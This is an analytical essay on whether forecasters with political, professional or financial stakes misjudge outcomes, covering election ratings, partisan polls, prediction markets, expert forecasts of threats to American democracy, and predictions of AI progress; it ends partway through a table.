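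Raters also have a professional stake in avoiding public mistakes, whatever their party. No result can contradict a "toss-up" rating, but a seat rated as leaning one way is an error if it goes the other. A rater who fears such errors will keep doubtful seats as toss-ups for as long as possible, and in a midterm most doubtful seats go to the opposition. When the Crystal Ball published its first ratings for 2026, it described them as showing an evenly divided race but added that the Democrats were bigger favourites than the ratings suggested, according to Rasmussen Reports' *the house democrats favored on what starts as a small battlefield*. Anyone who read those ratings as a forecast of the whole House would have mistaken caution about single seats for a belief about the total.

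Correcting for the raters' past errors would not have fixed their 2026 forecasts, either. Morris made that correction to all three sets of September ratings, and it raised the expected number of Democratic seats from 218 to 228, which covers ten seats of a miss of at least forty. The other thirty or more came from something the raters' earlier record did not contain, such as the Republican collapse in southern states. Kondik wrote that two days after the vote, no Republican win had been called in North Carolina, where the map was drawn to give the party eleven of fourteen seats.

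Morris and Jain both publish models that compete with the raters for readers, so criticising the raters suited them whether or not they were right. Their criticism still deserves some weight because they published it months before the vote, with figures that the results could test. They also see some value in the ratings. FiftyPlusOne includes them in its own model because raters talk to campaigns and hear about unreleased polls. The *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model*, which Jain's magazine The Argument publishes, adjusts for incumbency with an explicit rule that can be checked against past results, whereas raters weigh incumbency by judgement.

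### Polls paid for by one side

People who run campaigns have a stake in the result. FiftyPlusOne found that House and Senate polls sponsored by campaigns and partisan groups since 1998 have overstated support for the sponsor's side by about 2 points. It corrects such polls by that amount and gives them about half the usual weight.

A lean of 2 points can arise without anyone falsifying a poll. Suppose a campaign polls a race three times, with 500 people each time, and releases only the most favourable result. Chance errors in a sample of that size are typically about 2.2 points, so the best of three such polls will on average be about 1.9 points too high. The published forecast is strategic even though each poll is honest, because the campaign chose which one to release.

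Governments can have the same relationship with polling firms. Turkey and Hungary are useful cases because commentators there routinely classify firms as close to the government or independent of it, so we know before the vote which firms have a stake in the government winning. In both countries the governing party had great influence over the news media, which helped it win votes and made its real popularity harder for outsiders to judge.

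Before the first round of Turkey's presidential election on 14 May 2023, most independent pollsters had the opposition's Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu ahead of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. KONDA, one of the most respected, put Kılıçdaroğlu at about 49% and Erdoğan at about 44% a week before the vote. Pollsters close to the government, who had a stake in its success, were more accurate. They had Erdoğan ahead with around half of the vote, and he won 49.5% to Kılıçdaroğlu's 44.9% before winning the runoff two weeks later.

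Before Hungary's election in April 2022, independent pollsters mostly gave Viktor Orbán's governing party, Fidesz, a lead of a few points over a united opposition. Firms close to the government gave it a somewhat larger lead. Fidesz won by almost 20 points, so the firms close to the government had underestimated their own side. Propagandists would do the opposite, unless they thought a close race would bring out Fidesz voters. Honest polling error is a simpler explanation, since the independent firms erred in the same direction and by more.

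By the April 2026 election, the two groups of firms no longer agreed on who was leading. Independent firms showed Tisza, a new opposition party led by Péter Magyar, well ahead, while firms close to the government still showed Fidesz in front. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, and Orbán left office after sixteen years. This time the aligned firms' error favored their own side, and it was too large for sampling error to explain.

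The aligned firms gave the incumbent more support than the independent firms did in all three elections, as we would expect if political stakes biased the polls. But the aligned firms were more accurate in Turkey in 2023 and Hungary in 2022, and much less accurate in Hungary in 2026, so their record in the first two elections was a poor guide to the third. Independent pollsters are not necessarily neutral, either. Some have worked for opposition parties or openly disliked the government, and their errors in 2022 and 2023 leaned toward the opposition.

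Fear may also cause polling errors. Kuran's theory of preference falsification holds that people hide their dislike of a government that looks strong, which implies that polls in such countries should overstate support for the incumbent. But independent polls understated it in Turkey in 2023 and Hungary in 2022, so opponents hiding their views was not the main problem there. More likely, the polls reached too few government supporters, for example because people who distrusted the polling firm declined to answer.

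### Do the errors follow the preference?

The elections can now go side by side. The fourth column names the side that the forecasts made look stronger than it was.

| Election and forecasters | Expected | Result | Overrated side | Forecasters' known preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2005, experts | Christian Democrats about 6 points above their result | Their lead almost vanished | Opposition | Deliberately not asked |
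| EU referendum 2016, British experts | Remain | Leave, with 51.9% | Government's side | Mostly Remain, judging by the profession |
| Britain 2017, experts | Large Conservative majority | No majority | Government | Mostly against the Conservatives, judging by the profession |
| US House 2026, Cook | At most about 240 Democratic seats | At least 258 | President's party | Unknown |
| Turkey 2023, independent firms | Kılıçdaroğlu ahead | Erdoğan ahead by about 5 points | Opposition | Mixed, some for the opposition |
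| Turkey 2023, aligned firms | Erdoğan ahead, near 50% | Same | Little error | Government |
| Hungary 2022, independent firms | Fidesz ahead by a few points | Fidesz ahead by almost 20 | Opposition | Mixed, some for the opposition |
| Hungary 2022, aligned firms | A somewhat larger Fidesz lead | Same | Opposition | Government |
| Hungary 2026, independent firms | Tisza well ahead | Tisza won two thirds of seats | Little error | Mixed, some for the opposition |
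| Hungary 2026, aligned firms | Fidesz ahead | Same | Government | Government |

Experts don't consistently overrate incumbents. They did in Britain and the United States, but forecasters underrated incumbents in Germany in 2005, Turkey in 2023 and Hungary in 2022. The errors don't consistently match the forecasters' political preferences either. The clearest match is Hungary's politically aligned firms in 2026, and the British experts of 2016 are a plausible one. But the British experts of 2017 and Hungary's aligned firms in 2022 erred against their presumed wishes.

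The experts who erred all relied on the polls, or on a shared reading of them. The German experts copied the polls almost exactly, and the British experts of 2017 expected roughly what the polls implied. The polling error would have predicted an expert's error better than the expert's vote would have. This is consistent with Tetlock's finding that experts' politics explained little of their accuracy, but the evidence here is weaker than his because most of these groups never reported their preferences. The table also favours famous misses, so it probably makes almost every group look less accurate than its full record would.

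### How partisan traders can set a fair price

Prediction markets pay people to be right, and their prices are often accurate even though many traders are partisans. The best-known early evidence comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, small academic markets that American economists set up in 1988, in which traders buy shares whose payout depends on an election. Robert Forsythe, Thomas Rietz and Thomas Ross found that traders bought too many shares in the candidate they supported and were more optimistic than others about how that candidate would do. The market price was still accurate. They argued that this was because prices depend on a minority of active "marginal" traders, who make offers close to the current price and show less of this bias.

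A small market with invented numbers shows how this works. A share pays $1 if the Democrats win. There are 100 traders, and each will buy one share if the price is below what they think it is worth and sell one if the price is above it. Fifty are Democrats who think the chance is 75%, thirty are Republicans who think it is 35%, and twenty have no preference and think it is 55%. At a price of 55 cents, the fifty Democrats want to buy and the thirty Republicans want to sell. The twenty neutral traders are willing to trade either way at that price, so they sell the Democrats the other twenty shares. The price stays at 55 cents, which is the neutral traders' estimate, although the average trader puts the chance at 59% and four traders in five are biased.

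The result depends on neutral traders having enough money. Suppose sixty-five traders are Democrats, twenty-five are Republicans and only ten are neutral. At 55 cents, sixty-five people want to buy and at most thirty-five will sell, so the price rises to 75 cents, where some Democrats stop wanting to buy. The marginal traders are now partisans, so the price reflects their hopes. A market in which nearly everyone hopes for the same outcome, or in which the unbiased traders have little money to risk, can be as wrong as the partisans themselves.

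German evidence fits the first case. Andersson and colleagues describe an election market in which traders with a party preference held more shares in their own party but paid average prices or less for them. Party preference may therefore influence which shares traders own without much affecting what they pay.

The two largest public markets forecast the 2026 House election well. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities of a Democratic majority.

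| Forecaster | Final chance of a Democratic House | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne model | 98% | 0.0003 |
| Silver Bulletin model | 96% | 0.0016 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 |
| VoteHub model | 89% | 0.012 |
| Decision Desk HQ model | 84% | 0.026 |

These scores can't show who forecast best. With a single event, the Brier score ranks forecasters by how confident they were in the outcome that occurred, so someone who gave that outcome a 100% chance without looking at a poll would have beaten all of them. Morris also reports that his model beat Kalshi on each of the 95 days from 1 August, for both the House and the Senate, but those days share one result in each chamber, so they aren't independent tests.

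The forecasts differed more for the Senate, but this too is only one event. Final market prices implied about a 76% chance of a Democratic majority, compared with 79% from Morris's model, 82% from Silver Bulletin and an even chance from *The Economist*. The Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 seats.

If most traders had been Republicans hoping for a Republican House, market prices should have been well below the models' forecasts. From late May to election day, Kalshi averaged 84% and Polymarket 87%, slightly below the 89% average for Morris's model. But neither market publishes its traders' politics, and several other models finished below the market prices. The markets and models also weren't independent. FiftyPlusOne leaves market prices out of its model because traders read the models before they trade, so a forecast that used prices would partly be using its own output. Agreement between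 a market and a model may therefore mean only that the traders had looked at the model.

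## Do political scientists expect more damage to democracy than occurs?

Political scientists who forecast attacks on American democracy mostly agree that such attacks would be bad, whereas election forecasters often disagree about who ought to win. Wishful thinking should therefore lead the political scientists to underrate the danger. Bright Line Watch has surveyed political scientists about the state of American democracy since 2017, and since 2018 it has asked them how likely particular threats are. It emails about 10,000 academics at American universities and usually hears back from 500 to 1,000, according to *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024).

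### Sixty-nine bad events

After Andrew Little argued that experts were becoming too gloomy about democracy, the directors of Bright Line Watch invited him to check their own forecasts against what happened. John Carey, one of the directors, calls this "a good reality check for us" in Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025).

Little classed 73 of 82 events from four surveys as plainly bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that killed more than ten people. He could determine whether 69 of these had occurred, and each of the 69 had about 254 forecasts on average. Experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% occurred, an overestimate of 23 points. In the October 2024 survey, the average probability was 44% and only 11% occurred, an overestimate of 33 points.

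The October figure may exaggerate the problem, because some of the events depended on who won the presidential election. One such event was Donald Trump attacking the counting of mail votes as the totals moved toward the Democrats. Suppose an expert gave Trump an even chance of winning, and thought him 80% likely to do this if he was losing but only 8% likely if he was winning. The expert should then forecast 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 8% = 44%. Because Trump won, that forecast looks too high, though it would have looked too low if he had lost. One election result can decide many such questions together, which is why Little gives no confidence interval. He still doubts that chance explains the gap, because the gap is large and appears in every survey.

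Experts may also overestimate how likely any kind of change is, as the experts Tetlock studied did, and every one of these bad events would have been a change. Little could not separate this tendency from pessimism because the surveys asked about only nine neutral events.

### Who was most pessimistic

Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, but they still overstated the danger by almost 20 points and had a Brier score just under 0.20. Specialists in international relations, political theory and the politics of other countries did somewhat worse on both measures. Respondents from smaller subfields or from outside political science were the most pessimistic and barely beat the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. Tetlock's nuclear specialists also overestimated the danger in their field less than generalists did. Knowing a subject seems to reduce pessimism about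 it, even among people whose work becomes more important when the threat is greater.

The surveys also ask experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The quarter who gave it the lowest ratings made the most pessimistic forecasts, which were only slightly more accurate than always answering 50%. Experts who had answered one or two surveys were more pessimistic and less accurate than those who had answered ten or more. If alarm drew people into the project, we might expect the most frequent participants to be the most pessimistic.

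Experts' forecasts were most accurate for the events they thought least likely. Events they gave less than a 10% chance occurred 3% of the time, compared with an average forecast of 5%. Events they gave a 40% to 50% chance occurred less than a quarter of the time, and events they gave more than a 90% chance occurred 61% of the time.

### Correcting the forecasts

Like Forecaster D in the earlier example, the experts could tell likely events from unlikely ones but gave probabilities that were too high. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, only the indictment of President Joe Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023 occurred. Of the 16 events with a median above 75%, 13 occurred. About 15 of the 69 events (22%) occurred in total, so only about one of the 13 with medians from 50% to 75% did.

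Little's correction uses this in two steps.

1. Take the median of all the experts' forecasts for an event, which limits the influence of extreme answers.
2. Fit a smooth curve to past events, showing how often events with each median actually occurred, and replace the new median with the rate on the curve.

For example, the median expert forecast a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, would lose the post by June 2025. Past events with median forecasts around 50% had seldom occurred, so the curve lowers this one to 14%. It lowers a median of 70% to 41% and one of 80% to 65%, but barely changes forecasts close to 100%.

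| Forecasts | Unadjusted | Adjusted for past pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The numbers in the table are Brier scores. Little compares them with the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but always answering the base rate of 22% is a harder benchmark, scoring about 0.17. The unadjusted median only matches that. The adjusted median clearly beats it, at 0.10, but Little describes no test on events left out when he fitted the curve, so the method would probably do worse on new events.

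### The correction meets the second Trump term

In Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024), 539 political scientists forecast what Trump would do after his victory. Nine of the forecasts concerned plainly bad events whose outcomes were still open when Little did his analysis. Bright Line Watch published some of the adjusted figures below, and the rest come from interpolating or extending its curve.

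| Event | Median | Adjusted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department suspends a prosecution over the 2020 election or the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | 98% | 98% | Occurred |
| Trump pardons himself | 79% | about 63% | Open |
| Justice Department investigates Biden or another leading Democrat on the administration's orders | 75% | about 53% | Occurred |
| Trump creates a board to recommend removing generals | 70% | 41% | Open |
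| Administration detains and deports millions of immigrants | 67% | about 34% | Open |
| Trump's appointees challenge a broadcaster's licence | 65% | 30% | Disputed |
| Administration fires tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | about 27% | Occurred |
| Senate parliamentarian removed by 30 June 2025 | 50% | 14% | Did not occur |
| Trump tries to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | about 11% | Open |

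On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department to seek dismissal of the pending riot cases. Federal agencies fired about 24,000 recently hired employees within weeks, and the parliamentarian was still advising the Senate at the end of June 2025. The administration also prosecuted Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, who surely counts as a leading Democrat. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, a Trump appointee, pressured the ABC network before it briefly suspended a talk-show host in September 2025, but people can disagree about whether that amounts to challenging a licence.

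On the four events with clear outcomes, the adjustment worsened the medians' Brier score from 0.11 to 0.19, mainly because it cut the chance of mass firings from 63% to about 27%. But these four events favor the unadjusted medians, because an event with no deadline before the end of the term can be settled early only if it occurs. If none of the other five ever occurs, the scores over all nine will be 0.29 for the unadjusted medians and 0.17 for the adjusted ones. If any two of those five occur, not counting a self-pardon, the unadjusted medians will score better.

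The event totals show a similar pattern. Added together, the unadjusted forecasts implied that about six of the nine events would occur, and the adjusted ones fewer than four. Three have occurred with more than two years of the term left, so the adjusted total already looks a little low, while the unadjusted total may still turn out to be too high.

The correction does better on the September 2025 survey. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) reports experts' forecasts of events up to the end of 2026. For seven of these events, the original median can be paired with the adjusted one, in some cases by reading the curve backwards. Adjustment lowered the average of these medians from 69% to 42%. By August 2026 two of the seven events had occurred: officials had overridden normal procedures to pursue a critic of the president, and the government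 had tried to strip a naturalised American of citizenship over later conduct. If the other five do not occur by the end of the year, the unadjusted medians will score 0.36 and the adjusted ones 0.22. An eighth event, in which officials overrode procedures to protect one of the president's allies, also occurred, but the adjusted medians would still score better if it were included. The correction removes much of the exaggeration, though a score of 0.22 is still close to what answering 50% every time would give.

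A correction of this kind is estimated from forecasts made before Trump's second term, so it assumes that the future resembles those years. If a government breaks more rules than its predecessors, pessimistic forecasters will look better calibrated than they did before. Judging by the two surveys, this has happened to some extent, but not enough to justify the unadjusted forecasts.

### Experts, a crowd and machines

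Since September 2025 the project has also compared its experts with other forecasters. That December, it launched the US Democracy Threat Index with Metaculus, a website where anyone can make probability forecasts and have them scored. The index has 39 questions about possible attacks on democratic principles, each asked for both 2025–2026 and 2027–2028, and offers $10,000 in prizes for accuracy. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events still in use for the first period had occurred by August 2026. Four of these occurred before the index opened. Of the other seven, five were the events that Metaculus forecasters thought most likely.

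The forecasters had given the remaining two questions probabilities of 13% and 7%. The first was about a government contract worth over $100 million for a company that had donated $1 million to a group linked to Trump. The second was about a senior officer entering politics soon after active service, which a retired vice admiral had done by running for Congress. Both forecasts erred toward complacency, but wishful thinking is an unlikely cause, because the forecasters had apparently missed that the events had already happened. Two AI forecasting systems had detected them. FutureSearch gave the contract 92% and the officer 99%, and Preseen gave them 97% and 100%. Metaculus then settled both questions.

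AI forecasters are a useful comparison because they have no career or vote that depends on the answer, though they may have absorbed the opinions of the people whose writing trained them. They also forecast well. Preseen came third among more than 1,200 human and AI entrants in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026. But the three systems in the July 2026 comparison often disagreed with each other and with the crowd, as these forecasts for 2027–2028 show.

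| Event in 2027–2028 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's net worth reaches four times its level before office | 66% | 19% | 31% | 14% |
| Official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 45% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| Agency gives a firm a $100 million benefit after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president | 30% | 50% | 49% | 86% |
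| Two or more losing candidates for governor or senator refuse to concede | 27% | 48% | 23% | 55% |

Metaculus and the median AI forecast differed by 20 points or more on eight questions for 2027–2028. The Metaculus crowd was gloomier on five of them and more hopeful on three. Across all the open questions for that period, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.88, so they largely agreed on which events were likely.

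The agreement was much weaker for 2025–2026 (a correlation of 0.30) because forecasters disagreed about whether something that had already happened met the question's definition. Metaculus gave a 45% chance of an announced investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent, while Preseen and FutureSearch gave 84% and 89%. The definition covered presidents, vice-presidents, top congressional leaders and managers of earlier impeachments, so the prosecution of James did not count. Whether a pessimistic forecast looks right can depend on details of the definition like these.

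After adjustment, the political scientists no longer seemed more alarmed than the other forecasters. They gave a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, close to the 17% on Metaculus and below the AI systems' median of 37%. They gave a 24% chance that officials would tell law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027–2028, well below the 45% on Metaculus.

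Attacks on democracy don't always do the damage intended, and the July survey asked about this separately. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile Democrat in 2027–2028, experts gave a 79% chance that charges would follow and a 7% chance of a conviction by 2030. Little's analysis can't show whether such forecasts about consequences are too pessimistic, because the project has no record of them to check.

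### Why overrate what one dreads?

The experts in Little's data tended to overpredict outcomes they dislike, which is the opposite of wishful thinking.

Forecasts could be too pessimistic even without fear, because a respondent who knows little about a question may answer 50% to mean "I don't know". On a list of events of which 22% occur, that answer is 28 points too high on average. This would explain why the respondents furthest from American politics were the most pessimistic, and why their errors were close to those of someone who always answers 50%. It doesn't explain why events given a probability above 90% occurred only 61% of the time, since a respondent wouldn't answer 95% to mean "I don't know".

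Attention to bad scenarios could also inflate the forecasts. News coverage concentrates on threats, and the survey itself lists them. A political scientist who reads about firings at the Justice Department can easily imagine what might follow, but will rarely read about officials who quietly refuse to go along. Specialists in American politics probably know more about such resistance, which may be why their forecasts were less exaggerated.

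Some experts may feel a duty to warn and think missing a real threat is worse than raising a false alarm, like the intelligence officers who overstate the risk of a coup. One set of forecasts fits this explanation. In February 2024, experts gave a 90% chance that Trump would pardon himself and a 60% chance that he would try to stay in power after his term, which only makes sense if they assumed he would win. By November, when he had won and warning voters could no longer change the result, the figures had fallen to 79% and 45%. But new information or relief could also have lowered them. Democrats in the general public, who had no professional duty to warn anyone, became less gloomy too. In October they expected to rate American democracy at 32 out of 100 in 2027 if Trump won, and in November, after he had won, they expected to rate it at 51. The experts' answer rose only from 48 to 53.

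A forecast can also look wrong because warnings helped prevent the event. The project suggests that concern about Matt Gaetz, Trump's first choice for attorney general, may partly explain why his nomination failed. Little's data can't show how many of the events on his list didn't happen because people had warned about them.

Media rewards seem less important. An expert who predicts disaster may get more readers and interviews, but answers to the survey are anonymous. In October 2022, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues looked for signs of this incentive by asking experts how they used Twitter. The 11% who posted about American democracy at least weekly rated it at 66, compared with 65 among non-users and 68 among users who did not post regularly about it. The frequent posters were gloomier about the next five and ten years than other users, but not reliably gloomier than non-users. If publicity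 encouraged pessimism, we would expect them to be gloomier than both groups.

Partisanship is the hardest explanation to test, because the project does not ask experts which party they support. It leaves the question out so that experts feel it values their expertise. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared the experts with the public on 30 democratic principles, such as whether courts can limit the president. The experts' assessments had a correlation of about 0.80 with those of Democrats, while their agreement with Republicans was much weaker and fell sharply after the 2020 election. The researchers conclude that the sample probably leans Democratic, as American academics do, but add that Democrats may have judged some of these principles more accurately.

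In the July 2026 survey, experts expected to rate American democracy at 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican won without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican won with it. If the experts disliked Republicans in general, the gap between the first two figures should have been larger. They seem to fear mainly Trump and his movement. That fear could be a narrower form of partisan hostility, or a reasonable response to a president who had tried to overturn an election.

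The Hunter Biden indictment was the only event that occurred after experts had thought it unlikely, and it embarrassed a Democratic president. This fits partisan bias, but a single event proves little. A proper test would compare the signed errors of Republican and Democratic political scientists under presidents of both parties.

### Does pessimism lower democracy's grades?

Governments and researchers rely on experts' judgements of democracy as well as their forecasts. The best-known judgements come from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries' freedom, and Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a Gothenburg-based research project with about 4,200 country experts. Both have reported a global decline over the past decade. If political scientists overrate threats, some of that decline may not have happened.

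Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the decline in indicators that need little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Of 234 leaders who reached the end of their permitted terms between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to evade the limit, and such attempts showed no clear trend. The evidence on press freedom was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists after 2000 while murders of journalists fell from about 2008. Expert scores declined modestly over the same period. Little and Meng put the problem in the form of an equation:

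change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

If experts' bias is constant, it does not affect the change they report. Suppose democracy stays at 60 on a 100-point scale. Experts who always rate it 5 points too low will report 55 every year and no decline. If more alarming news leads them to rate it 8 points too low, they will report a fall to 52 even though democracy has not changed. Little and Meng suggest that such a shift could arise because greater media attention may reveal more abuses than people used to notice, or because experts worried about the United States may "want to see" other countries fit the same story. They think bias probably explains some of the difference but do not rule out that leaders have moved to subtler abuses.

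Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defend V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. Its experts answer narrow questions, such as how much violence accompanied an election, on scales with written definitions, rather than grading "democracy" as a whole. A statistical model then gives less weight to experts whose answers diverge from their colleagues', so a few pessimists can't move a country's score much. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model would probably miss a shift that affected all of a country's experts together, the kind Little and Meng worry about, but they found no evidence of one in separate tests.

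They also criticize alternative measures, such as counts of lost elections. Many elected leaders now weaken courts, the press and civil society while leaving elections in place, and these counts may miss this for years. Among the more democratic countries, Little and Meng's index has a correlation of only 0.16 with V-Dem's, so the two measure quite different things. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to define democracy. Someone who defines it as competitive elections should worry less about the past decade than someone who also includes independent courts.

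Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues asked whether the experts who rate countries for V-Dem are more pessimistic than other political scientists. V-Dem had invited 60 of the 544 political scientists who answered their question. The invited experts gave higher average ratings than the others to 12 of 13 countries, and those willing to work for V-Dem rated all 13 higher than those who were unwilling. This suggests that V-Dem doesn't recruit unusually pessimistic experts, but as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't detect pessimism shared by the whole profession. Most of the team belong to Bright Line Watch, and they say that if there is such a problem, they might be part of it.

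Little's forecasting results confirm that political scientists as a group exaggerate threats to democracy, and that those who exaggerate more tend to rate democracy lower. Across all the surveys, experts rated American democracy at 65 on average, compared with 70 among those whose forecasts leaned toward neither pessimism nor optimism. But the results also show that experts on a country are less pessimistic about it than other political scientists, which supports V-Dem's practice of using country specialists.

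The American grades fell most sharply between November 2024 and April 2025, from an average of 67 to 53. A steady pessimism of 5 points would have lowered both averages equally, so bias could explain the 14-point drop only if it had grown much larger in those five months. By July 2026 the average had risen to 60.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the only experiment on the question, conducted with 334 V-Dem experts. Of these, 88% believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who did also tended to see a decline in their own country of expertise. To test whether one belief caused the other, Marquardt and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group about global democracy first. That group rated their country's recent trend at 0.31, against 0.35 for the rest, on a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement).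 The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Experts also rated how restaurants in their country had changed, and here the reminder did matter. Those who had just thought about global democracy rated the trend at 0.63, against 0.71 for the others. The reminder apparently lowered their mood without changing their judgement of a subject they knew well. But experts who follow democracy for a living hardly need a reminder that it is in trouble, so a belief they already held could have affected both groups equally.

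Marquardt and colleagues then compared experts' opinions with the scores those experts gave their countries for 2012 and 2023. Changes in the scores followed the experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world. On the questions most closely related to liberal democracy, the coefficients were 0.16 and 0.09, respectively. V-Dem's researchers have a professional stake in this result, but they preregistered their main analyses, and Little and Meng commented on the design.

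*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia 2024) defends Freedom House against the suggestion that American worries influence its scores by pointing out that most of its analysts are based outside the United States. Yet *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), which uses observable facts to predict the scores that experts would give, finds that Freedom House's scores in particular have not followed recent patterns in those facts. It estimates that the world's average level of democracy has declined modestly or not at all, and that any decline began later than some indices suggest.

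Asking experts to rate the same invented country in different years would test more directly whether their standards are shifting, because an invented country can't change. Bright Line Watch has started to do something like this. Its experts rated an imaginary illiberal democracy in two consecutive surveys, with scores of 44 points in September 2025 and 47 in the next. Their rating of the United States rose from 54 to 58 over the same months. If the two descriptions of the imaginary democracy were identical, more generous scoring could explain most of the apparent improvement in the United States.

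## Do people with a stake in AI misjudge how fast it advances?

Most of Bright Line Watch's experts seem to have feared the same events, which made it hard to tell whether their forecasts reflected fear or knowledge. People who forecast AI have opposing stakes, and the dates for some of their forecasts have already passed.

### Who gains from which date

AI companies attract investors and staff with promises about their next systems. Their leaders and employees gain if others expect fast progress, and they may want to believe in it themselves. Both motives would lead them to forecast advances too early. The sums are large. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the value of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at $1 trillion.

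Sceptics who have argued for years that current AI methods will fail stand to lose their reputations if those methods succeed, so we would expect them to forecast advances too late. People who sell human judgement have a similar stake. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that markets superforecasters, objected to a research summary that called superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating them. The company may well be right about the summary, but its business depends on clients still wanting human forecasters.

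Researchers who need grants have conflicting incentives. Advanced AI has to look close enough to deserve money now, but a researcher who predicts it within five years may have to explain a failed forecast. The safest date to predict is around their own retirement, when they are less likely to have to answer for it. Researchers who study the dangers of AI also gain attention from early dates, while those who work on alternatives to the leading methods gain if the leading methods stall.

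People with a stake in AI can have opposite incentives on different questions. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and so carried little risk of automating research. The model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, adds that one of the 16 never directly answered the question. A higher estimate of the model's ability would have meant admitting a higher risk. Company staff might therefore understate what AI can do today while overstating what it will do in 2030.

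### Will it arrive before I die?

The earliest systematic test concerned a more personal stake, the expert's own survival. The Maes-Garreau law, which the writer Kevin Kelly named in 2007, holds that experts predict advanced AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range.

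The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. The author's likely date of death could be estimated for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) put AI within five years of that date. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each author's expected death, about nine would have fallen in that window by chance, so the law has little support.

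Wishful thinking doesn't require such precise timing, though. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing needs it to arrive before they die, and thirty years before would be better than one. A sharper test would compare predictions that older and younger people made in the same year. If wishful thinking influences those predictions, the older people should give earlier dates.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

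That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. According to Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the column Armstrong and Sotala took to mark experts actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible method. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but it is less widely known than the original claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, still reports that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

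Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build AGI expected it soonest, which is consistent with their stake biasing them. But someone who expects AGI in a century has little reason to spend a career on it, so selection would produce the same pattern. The data are also sparse. AI Impacts estimates that the biases it examined probably make public statements about AI less than a decade too optimistic, which is small compared with disagreements of fifty years or more.

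The early predictions that failed had all expected progress too soon. Expectations had changed by the 2010s, when AI researchers' median date for AGI was in the second half of this century, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). The next forecasts to be scored predicted slower progress than occurred.

### What the 2022 tournament expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, participants forecast and debated 172 questions, which ranged from the price of hydrogen to the chance of human extinction. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants made their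 last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. Three of the AI questions asked how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It did so in July 2025. The figures below are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

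| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
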